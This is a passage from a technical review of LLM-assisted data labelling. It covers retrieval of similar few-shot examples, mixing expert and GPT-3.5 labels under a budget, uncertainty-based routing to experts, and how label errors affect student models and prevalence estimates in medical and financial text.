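| GPT-3.5 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4 | 59.0 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

The first two columns differ only in how the example was chosen, so they show the effect of similarity most directly. Using a similar example added 3.6 points for GPT-3.5 and 6.0 for GPT-4. The last column also includes the benefit of having more examples.

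Here GPT-4, the stronger model, gained more than GPT-3.5, the opposite of the pattern on MedQA. The type of task may explain this, because the boundaries between the seven topics are partly a convention of the dataset. GPT-4's greater knowledge gave it no advantage over GPT-3.5 when both had one fixed example, but it may have been better at working out the convention from relevant examples.

The gains were smaller when the models answered questions. On PubMedQA, GPT-4 scored 71% with one fixed example, 72% with one similar example and 75% with five. The test has only 500 questions, so even the four-point rise could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 scored 69.5% with five examples, much higher than the 60.2% that Nori and colleagues recorded with five random examples, so adding examples does not always lower accuracy as much as it did in their test.

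Similar examples did not help with entity recognition of diseases and chemicals. On both datasets that Chen and colleagues tried, one similar example gave lower scores than one fixed example for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and adding further similar examples did not help. Their results for relation extraction were much the same. Five similar examples were GPT-4's best option on only four of their twelve datasets.

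Two years later, Ge, Das and colleagues (2025) reported large gains on entity recognition in *Retrieval augmented generation based dynamic prompting for few-shot biomedical named entity recognition*. They tested retrieval only on GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, having dropped GPT-3.5 because it consistently did worse than GPT-4 with fixed examples. Their random baseline is an average over four draws of examples.

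They also compared several ways of finding similar texts. One was an encoder of the same family that Zhang and colleagues used. Another was TF-IDF, an older method that counts the words two texts share and gives more weight to rare ones. In its basic form, the weight of a word in a text is

weight = (times the word occurs in the text) × log(texts in the pool / texts that contain the word)

In a pool of 200 texts, a word that appears in all of them gets a weight of log(200 / 200), which is zero. A disease name that appears in only two texts, once in each, gets a weight of log(200 / 2), or about 4.6. Two texts that mention the same unusual disease therefore count as very similar. The table gives GPT-4's F1 scores with five examples.

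| Dataset | What the labeller marks | Random examples | Similar by TF-IDF | Similar by encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC5CDR | Diseases and chemicals | 78.0 | 85.9 | 83.4 |
| MIMIC-III | Entities in clinical notes | 63.6 | 76.2 | 73.4 |
| NCBI Disease | Diseases in abstracts | 46.9 | 60.1 | 57.6 |
| Med-Mentions | A wide range of medical concepts | 37.5 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| Reddit-Impacts | Effects of drug use in Reddit posts | 27.6 | 28.5 | 33.7 |

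TF-IDF did best on the first three datasets, where writers tend to use standard terms. When a retrieved abstract contains the same disease name as the new one, it shows the model exactly which words the experts marked. The encoder did better on Reddit posts, probably because people there describe the same problem in many ways. An organisation with formal, repetitive text could start with TF-IDF, which needs little compute and no encoder.

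The advantage of similar examples over random ones often shrank when the prompt contained more examples. On the clinical notes, TF-IDF beat random choice by 12.7 points with five examples and by 6.7 with twenty. A larger random set is more likely to include a relevant example by chance. Retrieval also lowered some of Llama 3's scores. With ten examples, TF-IDF reduced the model's F1 on the clinical notes from 63.8 to 55.6.

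It is not clear why Ge and colleagues found a gain of 13 points on NCBI Disease when Chen and colleagues found a loss on the same dataset. Part of the reason may be that retrieved examples made up for weaknesses in Ge and colleagues' prompt that Chen and colleagues' prompt did not have. With no example or one fixed example, GPT-4 scored 59.9 in Chen and colleagues' tests, about the same as it scored with retrieval in Ge and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differed and the scoring methods may have too. Even so, when retrieval produces a large gain, it is worth checking whether clearer instructions would have produced much of it.

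### Financial sentiment

Zhang and colleagues don't report how accurate GPT-3.5's labels are for Financial PhraseBank. They report only the scores of student models trained on those labels, and those scores also depend on how the training went.

Wei and Liu (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Good In-Context Learners for Financial Sentiment Analysis?*, compared a zero-shot prompt with four sets of six examples on similar tasks: random ones, ones as different from each other as possible, ones that a language model had judged difficult, and cluster centres. A program finds the cluster centres by grouping similar texts in the pool and taking the text nearest the middle of each group. The study did not test retrieval, since all four methods choose examples without regard to the item to be labelled.

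The choice of examples made little difference to GPT-3.5's accuracy. On FiQA, a set of financial headlines and social media posts, it scored 66.67% without examples and 67.33% with the best set, a difference of one correct label out of 150. On financial news from Twitter, it scored 75.13% without examples, 76.31% with random examples and 79.02% with examples from cluster centres.

The 3.9-point gain from cluster centres on Twitter is uncertain. Wei and Liu list 2,388 test posts, but some of their percentages do not match any whole number of correct labels out of 2,388. All of them match a whole number out of 591, so the models probably labelled only 591 posts. If so, the margin of error for a difference is almost five points, and the gain could be due to chance. Their Twitter results for all ten models are more informative. Cluster centres beat random examples for seven, tied for one and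 lost for two, with an average gain of 1.4 points.

On FiQA, the examples mainly helped models recognise neutral texts, which they often mislabelled without examples. This suggests retrieval could help on PhraseBank, where most of the difficulty is at the boundary between neutral and positive. For a borderline sentence, an example near that boundary should be more useful than one typical of its label. However, Wei and Liu's difficult examples, taken from near the boundaries, did no better overall than the cluster centres. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues measured whether the nearest cases improve sentiment labels. In Li and colleagues' tests, five ordinary examples barely helped GPT-3.5 on PhraseBank, which gives no reason to expect a large gain.

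### Very small pools

In *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, Chai and Zomorrodi (2025) compared similar examples with random ones on decisions about patients. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 teaching cases from a medical manual. For each case, the models chose from lists of possible diagnoses, urgent steps, tests and treatments. The prompts followed Medprompt but used three examples instead of five, either the most similar cases in the pool or random ones.

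Similar examples did not consistently beat random ones, and neither version of Medprompt consistently beat a plain prompt. With similar examples, GPT-4o's score for choosing tests rose from 30.8% to 50.7%, but its score for listing possible diagnoses fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. Few of the differences in the study were statistically significant.

This is weak evidence against retrieval, because the pools were tiny. Chai and Zomorrodi put about 30% of the cases for each task into the pool. Only ten cases included a question about urgent steps, which left about three in the pool, so the "similar" and "random" prompts must have contained nearly the same examples. The pool for the task of choosing tests had about six cases, so on average half of the three random examples would also have been among the three most similar.

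The gain on tests is harder to interpret because the main score, the share of correct options that the model selected, does not penalise wrong selections. A model can therefore raise its score by selecting more options. The study reports precision only in a supplement.

The fall in the diagnosis score is still a useful warning. Medprompt makes the prompt much longer and adds step-by-step reasoning, which other researchers have found to lower accuracy on clinical text. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that long prompts may lead a model to give less weight to the details of the case. They did not test retrieval without the added reasoning, so their results don't show which part of the method lowered the score.

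### When retrieval pays

Retrieval is most likely to help when experts have made the same kind of decision many times and the model could not have guessed how they would decide. Sorting papers into a dataset's own topics is one example, and marking disease names that recur across abstracts may be another. An organisation whose model lacks the relevant facts should try a newer model first, because retrieval is a poor substitute for that knowledge. Bodner's tests showed that newer models can still gain from similar examples, but the gain may be smaller on tasks with only two or three labels.

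The cost of retrieval depends on whether the organisation already has expert labels. If it has a few hundred for another purpose, such as training a student model, retrieval adds little cost, because five similar examples make the prompt about as long as five fixed ones do and the search can run on an ordinary computer. On a backlog of 10,000 items, a gain of three points, like GPT-3.5's on Headline, would mean about 300 fewer wrong labels. If experts have to label a pool from scratch, their work will probably cost far more than the model. But if the pool comes from the backlog, those items will have expert labels even if retrieval fails.

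Published gains vary too much to predict the result for a new task, so the organisation needs a trial on its own text. It should keep some expert-labelled items out of the pool and label them with three prompts: instructions only, five fixed examples and five similar ones. The instructions should be as clear as possible from the start, because otherwise some of the gain from retrieval may come from making up for unclear instructions.

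A gain in a small trial can easily be due to chance. Suppose that on 200 items, replacing the fixed examples with similar ones corrects 26 wrong labels but makes 14 correct labels wrong, a net gain of six percentage points. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time. With 500 items and the same proportions, the split would be 65 to 35, and one at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

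If similar examples do no better than fixed ones, the fixed prompt is better for confidential text because it exposes only five cases from the pool.

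## Dividing a labelling budget between experts and GPT-3.5

Expert labels can train a student model directly or serve as examples that improve GPT-3.5's labels. An organisation that can afford only a few hundred has to choose carefully which items its experts label. Zhang and colleagues proposed a method for choosing them called interactive multi-fidelity learning. "Fidelity" means how reliable a source of labels is, and experts have higher fidelity than GPT-3.5.

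The main test used 1,000 labels, 200 from experts and 800 from GPT-3.5, to train a student model, Dolly 2.0, an open model with three billion parameters. Students trained on this mix scored higher on all four datasets than students trained on 600 expert labels. That would be a large saving, but some of the scores are hard to believe.

### The method, round by round

Experts first label a small random set of items, and the student trains on it so that it has some idea of the task. Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of this set or say whether it counts towards the 200. Each of the five rounds then works as follows:

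1. Draw a random subset of the unlabelled items and compute their embeddings.
2. Group the embeddings into as many clusters as there are labels to buy in the round, and take the item nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. Have the student label these items, and rank them by how unsure it is.
4. Send the items at the top of the ranking to the experts, and add their labels to the example pool.
5. Have GPT-3.5 label the rest, with the five most similar cases from the pool in each prompt.
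6. Train the student further on the round's new labels.

| Round | Expert labels | GPT-3.5 labels | Expert labels so far | All labels so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| 2 | 50 | 160 | 150 | 470 |
| 3 | 25 | 160 | 175 | 655 |
| 4 | 13 | 160 | 188 | 828 |
| 5 | 12 | 160 | 200 | 1,000 |

The number of expert labels roughly halves each round, and the last round uses the rest. Buying most of them early gives GPT-3.5 a reasonably large example pool from the start.

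The student's uncertainty about an item is one minus the probability of its most probable label. If the student gives a PhraseBank sentence a 50% chance of being positive, 45% neutral and 5% negative, its uncertainty is 0.50. If it gives another sentence a 90% chance of being neutral, its uncertainty is 0.10, and that sentence would probably go to GPT-3.5.

Clustering adds variety to the sentences the experts label. Otherwise, they might receive dozens of nearly identical sentences about narrowing losses, all of which the student model is uncertain about for the same reason. The uncertainty ranking is also needed, because the experts would spend much of their time on sentences the student already labels correctly if it were left out.

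The training step also gives each expert label more weight than each GPT-3.5 label. It averages the student's error separately over the expert labels and the GPT-3.5 labels, then adds the two averages, so each group has the same total weight whatever its size. An expert label counts 1.6 times as much as a GPT-3.5 label in round 1 (160 / 100) and about 13 times as much in round 5 (160 / 12). This limits the damage from GPT-3.5's mistakes but gives any expert mistake in the last rounds a lot of influence.

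Zhang and colleagues used the datasets' existing gold labels in place of live experts, revealing them as the method called for them. The results therefore don't account for the difficulty of asking real experts to come back five times, including twice for about a dozen items. On PhraseBank, the gold labels were also majority votes, so they were more reliable than one expert's opinion.

### How well the students scored

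The table gives the students' average scores over three runs, as F1 for the financial datasets and accuracy for the medical ones.

| Labels used for training | PhraseBank | Headline | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert | 38.74 | 65.76 | 65.28 | 48.77 |
| 600 expert | 43.16 | 74.13 | 70.15 | 58.31 |
| 1,000 expert | 49.24 | 81.92 | 75.08 | 80.23 |
| 1,000 GPT-3.5 | 39.53 | 72.79 | 66.87 | 48.03 |
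| 200 expert and 800 GPT-3.5 | 47.88 | 81.09 | 73.76 | 67.98 |

On PhraseBank, Headline and PubMedQA, the mix beat 1,000 GPT-3.5 labels by about seven or eight points and came within 1.4 points of 1,000 expert labels. Scores typically varied by about a point between runs, so the gaps between the mix and the expert labels could be due to chance. On MedQA, the mix beat GPT-3.5's labels by 20 points but fell 12 points short of the expert labels.

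Zhang and colleagues list 500 training items and 500 test items for PubMedQA, which together make up all of its expert-labelled questions. They do not explain how they trained a student on 600 or 1,000 expert labels, which would require using test questions or items from outside the expert-labelled set. PubMedQA also has 211,300 artificially generated questions, but their labels are less reliable. If the training items included test questions, the scores are too high.

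### Which parts of the method mattered

Zhang and colleagues also changed one part of the method at a time.

| Version | PhraseBank | Headline | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 47.88 | 81.09 | 73.76 | 67.98 |
| Random examples in GPT-3.5's prompts | 42.09 | 73.98 | 67.44 | 63.56 |
| Random choice of items to label | 41.94 | 74.32 | 66.03 | 63.77 |
| Same number of expert labels every round | 46.34 | 80.28 | 72.05 | 66.11 |
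| One round instead of five | 43.72 | 75.48 | 68.90 | 63.79 |
| 100 expert and 900 GPT-3.5 labels | 43.66 | 75.41 | 70.88 | 61.44 |
| 50 expert and 950 GPT-3.5 labels | 40.76 | 73.65 | 68.18 | 52.38 |

Replacing the similar examples in GPT-3.5's prompts with random ones lowered the student's score by 4.4 to 7.1 points. The 7.1-point drop, on Headline, is larger than the change in the labels alone would suggest. Retrieval raised the score of GPT-3.5's Headline labels by only 3.3 points over five ordinary examples, and GPT-3.5 supplied 80% of the training labels, so the training set as a whole improved by about 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, though the two comparisons may have used different pools and items.

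With only 50 expert labels, the students did little better than those trained on GPT-3.5's labels alone, except on MedQA. Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons: GPT-3.5 has too few examples to draw on, and the student is too poorly trained at first to judge which items are hard.

Choosing items at random lowered scores by 4.2 to 7.7 points compared with the full method. A simpler rule, which ranks items by a weighted sum of variety and uncertainty, scored within two points of the full method on Headline and within about one point on MedQA.

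In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) found that selecting which items to label did not reliably beat random choice, whether the labels came from people or from a language model. They trained student models to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. They tested four selection rules, two based on uncertainty and two on variety, with four student models and ten runs each. They had already limited the comments to those about immigration, which may have left less for a selection rule to do. Still, they used more runs than Zhang and colleagues, who used three, so a budget shouldn't rely on a six-point gain from selection.

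Running the method in a single round lowered performance by four to six points. Many organisations may accept this drop because the experts can label all 200 items in one sitting and the student model needs training only once.

### Why the PhraseBank students did so badly

The PhraseBank scores reflect the student's limitations more than the quality of the labels. Even with 1,000 expert labels, the student's F1 was only 49, while answering "neutral" every time would give a weighted F1 of 44. GPT-3.5 labelled the same kind of sentence with 78% accuracy without any examples. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but that cannot account for a gap this wide.

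Wrong labels cannot be the cause, because all 1,000 were gold labels. The student's size also explains little, since replacing the student with a version of Dolly four times as large raised scores by an average of 2.7 points across the four datasets.

The published training settings suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the student may have learned very little. It made three passes over the labels and updated its parameters once per 64 items, so 1,000 labels gave it about 47 updates (3 × 1,000 / 64). The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was set to rise over the first 100 updates. If Zhang and colleagues used these settings as listed, training ended before the learning rate reached half its intended value.

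An organisation with PhraseBank's task would have done better to use GPT-3.5's labels than to train this student. On the other datasets, the student trained on the mix scored higher than GPT-3.5, though not by much on two of them: 81.1 against 79.4 with retrieval on Headline, and 73.8 against 71.6 zero-shot on PubMedQA. A student can still be worth having if the model must run on the organisation's own machines, but the organisation should compare its score with GPT-3.5's before relying on it.

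### Are the MedQA scores believable?

If the gold labels are all correct and GPT-3.5 with retrieval is right 59.45% of the time, the expected accuracy of the mixed MedQA labels is

0.20 × 100% + 0.80 × 59.45% = 67.6%

The student scored 67.98%, almost the same. This is more surprising on MedQA than it would be on a task like PhraseBank, because MedQA has no categories to learn. To answer a new exam question, the student must already have the relevant medical knowledge or have learned it from the training questions, and 1,000 questions cover only a small part of medicine.

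The score of 80.23% with 1,000 expert labels is even harder to explain. The table compares it with published MedQA scores for other small models.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Medical training | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 10,178 MedQA questions | 37.7 |
| BioMedLM | 2.7 | Biomedical papers, then MedQA questions | 50.3 |
| Mistral 7B (2024 test) | 7 | Exam questions, including a second exam dataset | 63.0 |
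| Dolly 2.0 | 3 | 200 MedQA questions | 48.8 |
| Dolly 2.0 | 3 | 1,000 MedQA questions | 80.2 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (2026) | 4 | Specialised medical model | 69.1 |
| MedPsy (2026) | 1.7 | About 10 million synthetic items | 75.1 |
| MedPsy (2026) | 4 | About 10 million synthetic items | 84.4 |

GPT-Neo is the closest match to Dolly, since both descend from EleutherAI's general-purpose models and are about the same size. Bolton, Venigalla and colleagues (2024), in *BioMedLM*, trained it on ten times as many MedQA questions, but it scored less than half as much. Their own model, pretrained only on biomedical papers, reached 50.3%, or 54.7% with extra exam questions. The score for Mistral 7B comes from *Assessing The Potential Of Mid-Sized Language Models For Clinical QA* (2024).

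Small models have improved a great deal since then, but 80% is still a high score for one. Google's medical model MedGemma 1.5 scored 69.1%, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). In *MedPsy*, Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues (2026) exceeded 80% with a four-billion-parameter model. However, they started from a much stronger base model, which scored 70.9% before any medical training, and used about 10 million synthetic training items written with the help of much larger models.

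The scores also rise oddly as the number of expert labels grows, from 48.8% with 200 labels to 52.5% with 400, 58.3% with 600, 72.5% with 800 and 80.2% with 1,000. Extra labels usually help less and less, but here the step from 600 to 800 added 14 points, more than the previous two steps combined. When Zhang and colleagues picked the 1,000 questions at random, the student scored only 70.2%, ten points lower with the same number of correct labels. That is still far above anything comparable from that period.

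Test questions in the training data or a scoring mistake could produce scores like these. The paper does not establish whether either happened. Until someone reproduces the MedQA results, they are not good evidence for the method, and neither is the mix's 20-point advantage over GPT-3.5's labels.

### Using the labeller's uncertainty instead of the student's

Zhang and colleagues send experts the items that are hard for the student model. These may be the most useful items for training it, but they are not necessarily the ones GPT-3.5 gets wrong. An organisation that wants the labels themselves to be correct should send its experts the items GPT-3.5 is likely to mislabel.

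A student model trained on machine labels may also be overconfident when it is wrong. In Hakimi and colleagues' tests, students trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11 to 30% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 2 to 14% for students trained on human labels. These items would rank low on uncertainty, so they would never reach an expert.

The simplest way to get the labeller's uncertainty is to ask for it. *Enhancing Text Classification through LLM-Driven Active Learning and Human Annotation* (Rouzegar and Makrehchi, 2024) prompted GPT-3.5 for a percentage confidence in each label, used human labels wherever this fell below a threshold, and then trained a simple classifier. The table gives the classifier's F1, multiplied by 100, and the cost of the labels when it was trained on a tenth of each dataset.

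| Dataset | GPT-3.5 only | People below 70% | People below 80% | People below 90% | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82.0 ($0.46) | 85.5 ($74) | 85.2 ($219) | 85.3 ($369) | 86.0 ($423) |
| Fake news | 81.0 ($1.53) | 81.0 ($7) | 78.9 ($40) | 90.1 ($438) | 90.7 ($1,409) |
| Film genres | 35.3 ($0.81) | 37.7 ($6) | 26.9 ($126) | 62.1 ($263) | 60.4 ($745) |

On film reviews, a threshold of 70% gave nearly the full benefit of human labels for about a sixth of the price. On the other two datasets, human labels didn't help much until the threshold reached 90%, and at 80% the classifier did worse than with GPT-3.5's labels alone. An organisation couldn't know the right threshold in advance and would have to find it by testing on items with known labels.

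Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, worked out how to set the threshold so that the share of wrong labels stays below a chosen limit. The user picks the limit, say 5%, and how certain to be of meeting it, say 95%. The method then goes like this:

1. Have the model label every item and give each label an uncertainty score.
2. Have experts label a random sample.
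3. For each possible threshold, find the share of the sample, m, on which the model's score is below the threshold and its label is wrong.
4. Compute an upper bound for that share in the whole dataset: m + 1.645 × s / √n, where n is the size of the sample and s is the standard deviation, here √(m(1 − m)).
5. Take the highest threshold before the bound passes the limit, and have experts label everything at or above it.

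Suppose a firm has 10,000 headlines, and experts label a random 500. With a threshold that leaves 60% of headlines to the model, the model's label is wrong on 17 of the 500, so m is 3.4% and the bound is 4.7%. A threshold that leaves 65% to the model gives 20 errors and a bound of 5.4%, which is over the limit, so the firm uses the lower threshold. Its experts label the 500 sampled headlines and about 3,800 of the others, which saves them 57% of the work.

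The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are poor, but then the experts have to label more. It assumes the experts are always right. It also covers the dataset as a whole, so the errors could still be concentrated in one rare category.

In *HyPAC*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a second threshold, so that moderately difficult items go to a slower reasoning model and only the hardest go to people. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the cost by 78.5% compared with having people label everything, and the error rate stayed under 5%. They have not tested it on medical or financial text. They also found that scores computed from the model's probabilities were more reliable than confidence stated in words, the only kind Rouzegar and Makrehchi's method could use.

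Agreement between models is another possible signal, which *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) uses for historical documents. This avoids relying on one model's confidence, but independent models can still agree on a wrong label. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that people who see a model's label before choosing their own tend to defer to it and do not work any faster. It is therefore safer to show experts the item without GPT-3.5's answer.

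### What the labels cost

Zhang and colleagues measure their budget in labels rather than money, which they acknowledge is a limitation. If an expert earns $60 an hour and takes two minutes per item, each expert label costs $2. At the 2023 price of $0.0015 per 1,000 tokens, a GPT-3.5 label with five retrieved examples costs about $0.002 if the prompt has around 1,300 tokens.

| Labels bought | Cost | Headline | PubMedQA |
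|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GPT-3.5 | $2.00 | 72.79 | 66.87 |
| 100 expert and 900 GPT-3.5 | $201.80 | 75.41 | 70.88 |
| 200 expert | $400.00 | 65.76 | 65.28 |
| 200 expert and 800 GPT-3.5 | $401.60 | 81.09 | 73.76 |
| 600 expert | $1,200.00 | 74.13 | 70.15 |
| 1,000 expert | $2,000.00 | 81.92 | 75.08 |

If the student scores are right, adding 800 GPT-3.5 labels to 200 expert ones costs $1.60 and raises the Headline score by 15 points. The mix costs 80% less than 1,000 expert labels and does almost as well.

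The real saving would be smaller, because the organisation needs instructions and a set of expert-labelled test items whoever does the labelling. If the instructions take 20 hours of an expert's time ($1,200) and the test set has 500 items ($1,000), the totals become $2,601.60 and $4,200, a saving of 38%. These fixed costs matter less on a larger job. Expert labels could also cost much more. A label as reliable as PhraseBank's, which draws on five to eight opinions, would cost $10 to $16 at the same rate.

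Published savings are worth recalculating in the same way. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026) puts the cost of labelling 42,000 lines by hand at A$87,500, with three people labelling each song at 120 lines an hour and A$25 an hour. At those rates, one person would label every line in 350 hours for A$8,750, and three people would cost A$26,250. The published figure matches the cost of ten people labelling every line. The model's labels would still be far cheaper, at under A$75, but the saving is less than a third of what the paper reports.

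Budgeting by number of labels instead of dollars also counts a GPT-3.5 label the same as an expert label. Zhang and colleagues had 3,000 unlabelled items and stopped at 1,000 labels. At the prices above, GPT-3.5 could have labelled the other 2,000 for $4, but they did not test whether this would have helped.

Hakimi and colleagues tested something similar, using a newer model than GPT-3.5 and crowd workers instead of experts. GPT-5.2 labelled about 25,000 comments for $28 ($0.001 each), while the crowd workers labelled 3,800 for $316 ($0.083 each). The table gives the macro F1 of the four student models, multiplied by 100.

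| Student model | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | About 25,000 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 72.6 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| gbert-base | 73.5 | 73.6 | 75.9 |
| xlm-r-base | 72.5 | 72.4 | 75.2 |
| german-bert | 74.0 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

Three of the four students did better with the larger set of machine labels than with the human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. german-bert did worse with the larger set than with either the human labels or the smaller set of machine labels. The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. GPT-5.2 answered separately, yes or no, whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it was hostile. When it answered a single combined question instead, students trained on 3,800 of its labels scored 1.8 to 5.0 points lower.

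Earlier results were less favourable to machine labels. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Mohta and colleagues in which student models trained on model labels consistently did worse than those trained on human labels. GPT-5.2 is a much stronger labeller than the models of that time, and the human labels in the TikTok study came from crowd workers who often disagreed. GPT-3.5's labels would have compared less well with those of careful experts.

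When machine labels are this cheap, it makes sense to have GPT-3.5 label every item the experts do not, then train one student model on all the labels and another on the expert labels alone. If the first student does no better on the test items, the machine labels can be left out at a loss of only a few dollars.

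## What wrong machine labels do to trained models and research findings

The harm from wrong labels depends on which items are wrong as well as how many. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. Random error has no consistent direction, as when a labeller mislabels one clinic note in ten regardless of topic. Systematic error follows a pattern, as when most of the mistakes are on one topic or one style of writing. Two sets of labels with the same accuracy can have very different effects on a student model, a count of patients or a trading signal.

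### Random errors and the best decision rule

Suppose that experts would give the tag "price up" to 70% of the headlines with a certain ambiguous wording. The best a student can do with that wording is to answer yes every time. Now suppose a labeller gives the wrong answer on a random 20% of headlines. The share of these headlines with a yes label becomes

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

Yes is still the majority label, so the best rule has not changed. In general, if p is the true share of yes answers and e is the error rate,

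labelled share − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

If the labelling error rate e is below ½, the labelled share stays on the same side of ½ as the true share. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) proved this for two-class tasks as part of a more general theorem in *Classification with imperfect training labels*. At e = ½ the labels contain no information, and above ½ the best rule reverses.

The student model needs more data when some labels are wrong, because correct labels then hold a narrower majority. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) gives a bound for a simple majority vote in which the number of examples grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2e)², where e is the share of wrong labels. Compared with error-free labels, the bound requires 1.6 times as many examples if 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. The bound is loose,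 and in practice fewer examples are usually enough.

Some training methods don't find the best rule. Cannings and colleagues simulated a task in which one class was nine times as common as the other and 30% of the labels were flipped at random. With enough data, two common methods came close to the lowest possible error rate of 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method, stayed above that rate however much data it had. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that neural networks, which include the student models discussed here, can reach the best rule as the data grows without limit.

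Uneven errors can change which rule fits the labels best. Suppose the labeller misses 40% of the true yes headlines but never gives a false yes. Of the ambiguous headlines, 70% are truly yes, but only 42% (0.70 × 0.60) now have a yes label, so 28% are mislabelled. A student that matches these labels as well as possible will answer no to every ambiguous headline and be wrong on 70% of them.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) considers an adversary who can choose whether to flip a label, but only for labels selected at random. If a perfect rule exists and the adversary can change fewer than half of the labels, learning is no harder than with random errors. Errors become a problem when they concentrate on particular kinds of item, or when they run mostly in one direction on ambiguous items. If GPT-3.5 labelled most sentences about narrowing losses as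 negative, a model trained on those labels would learn to do the same, and more labels from GPT-3.5 would only make it more confident in the mistake.

### Whether students correct or inherit a language model's errors

Overall student scores, such as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, cannot show whether a student repeats its labeller's mistakes. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement*. They trained small BERT models to choose which of nine relations links two items in a sentence. Some students learned from expert labels they had deliberately corrupted, and others from labels that language models had produced with zero-shot prompts. The table gives the students' accuracy on correct labels, in per cent.

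| Source of the training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the student |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels, half changed at random | 50.0 | 65.1 |
| Expert labels, half changed in a fixed pattern | 50.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.5 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.7 | 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.2 | 54.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 58.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 42.7 | 49.3 |

When the label errors were random, the student model corrected many of them and ended up 15 points more accurate than its labels. With language-model labels, the average gain was four points, so the students reproduced most of the errors. When the errors followed a fixed pattern, so that any wrong label for a given class was always the same one, the student was less accurate than its labels. The comparison is slightly rough because Ye and colleagues measured the language models' accuracy on the test items rather than the training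 items.

Ye and colleagues counted which relations the language models confused, and these errors also looked systematic. Accuracy varied widely between relations, and three models made similar mistakes.

This was a hard task, and about half the labels were wrong. On a financial task, deciding whether a sentence makes a numerical claim, Llama 3 70B was 89.9% accurate zero-shot, and the student trained on its labels was 90.5% accurate. With examples in the labeller's prompt, the figures were 95.5% and 95.1%. Both times the student was about as accurate as its labeller, which is sufficient if the labeller is accurate enough for the task.

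Ye and colleagues' method corrects some inherited errors during training. It uses the labels of similar texts to identify plausible labels for each item, then trains a second model to choose among them. The method raised accuracy from 51.6% to 64.3% for students trained on Llama 3's relation labels, and from 90.5% to 93.6% for those trained on its zero-shot financial labels. It relies on similar texts having mostly correct labels, so it should help least where the labeller mislabels a whole group of similar texts.

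*Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) shows that near-random errors in GPT-4's labels do little harm to models trained on them, but it does not test systematic errors. Across 14 tasks, BERT models trained on 1,250 GPT-4 labels did about as well as those trained only on the labels that GPT-4 gave consistently when asked repeatedly. F1 was 0.004 higher with the inconsistent labels included. Filtering for consistency removes only unstable labels, so a mistake that GPT-4 makes every time stays in both training sets.

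### Counting a rare condition

Even random errors, which leave the best decision rule alone, can ruin a count. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its notes record a certain condition. Sensitivity is the share of notes with the condition that the labeller flags, which is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of notes without it that the labeller correctly leaves unflagged. The share of notes with a flag is then

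observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If 5% of notes record the condition, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the observed rate is

0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.045 + 0.095 = 14%

The labels make the condition look nearly three times as common as it is. In 10,000 notes the breakdown is:

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
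| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flagged notes (32%) are correctly flagged. The labeller is accurate on 90% of notes, but notes without the condition are so common that the tenth it wrongly flags outnumber all the true cases. A hospital that used the flags to invite patients for treatment would contact about two people without the condition for every one with it.

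Labelling errors also distort trends and comparisons. If the condition rose from 5% to 10% of notes, the observed rate would rise only from 14% to 18%. If a second hospital had the same true rate of 5% but wrote its notes in a style that lowered specificity to 80%, its observed rate would be 23.5%. An analyst could easily mistake the difference in writing style for a difference in health.

### Comparing two groups of patients

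*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates a study of whether a new antibiotic causes more adverse reactions than an older drug. A labeller reads the notes of 10,000 patients to decide whether each had a reaction. In the simulation, the new drug multiplies the odds of a reaction by 2.7. The table shows what the study would find with three invented labellers, after converting the published estimates into odds.

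| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | × 2.7 |
| 15% of labels wrong at random | 85.0% | × 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug, 1% of those to the old | 93.6% | × 1.4 |
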